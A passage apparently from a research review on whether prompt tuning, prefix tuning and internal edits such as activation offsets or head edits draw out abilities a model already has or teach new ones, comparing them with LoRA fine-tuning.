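As another control, *Probing via Prompting* (2022) applied prefix-tuning to GPT-2 with random weights. This model did barely better than always giving the most common answer, while the same method worked well on the pretrained model. A prefix can evidently learn simple facts about its training data, such as how often each label occurs, but most of its success depends on what pretraining has put into the weights.

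*Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (Genewein, Li et al., 2025) gives a theoretical reason to expect this from prompts. A model trained on many tasks behaves as if it had a prior over which tasks are likely and updated it on the evidence in the prompt. A prompt can therefore shift the model towards one of the tasks it was trained on, but for some other tasks no prompt is good enough, and only changing the weights will help. The argument applies less directly to offsets and other internal edits, which can put a model into states that no sequence of words would produce.

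Comparisons with LoRA leave open whether head edits can teach a model new abilities. LoFiT matches LoRA on small datasets, but LoRA may also be only eliciting existing abilities there. LoRA does better with more data, perhaps because it can learn things that head edits can't, or because it has many more trainable parameters.

Two results count against a strict division between eliciting and teaching. A prefix taught a small transformer a task it had never done, sorting numbers and then adding one, by combining skills it already had. Constant vectors gave an image model's pictures most of their resemblance to invented people. The model presumably knew the hairstyles and face shapes already, but not each person's particular combination, much of which the vectors supplied. The vectors were least successful with the fine details that made each person recognizable, which an equally large LoRA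 correction captured better.
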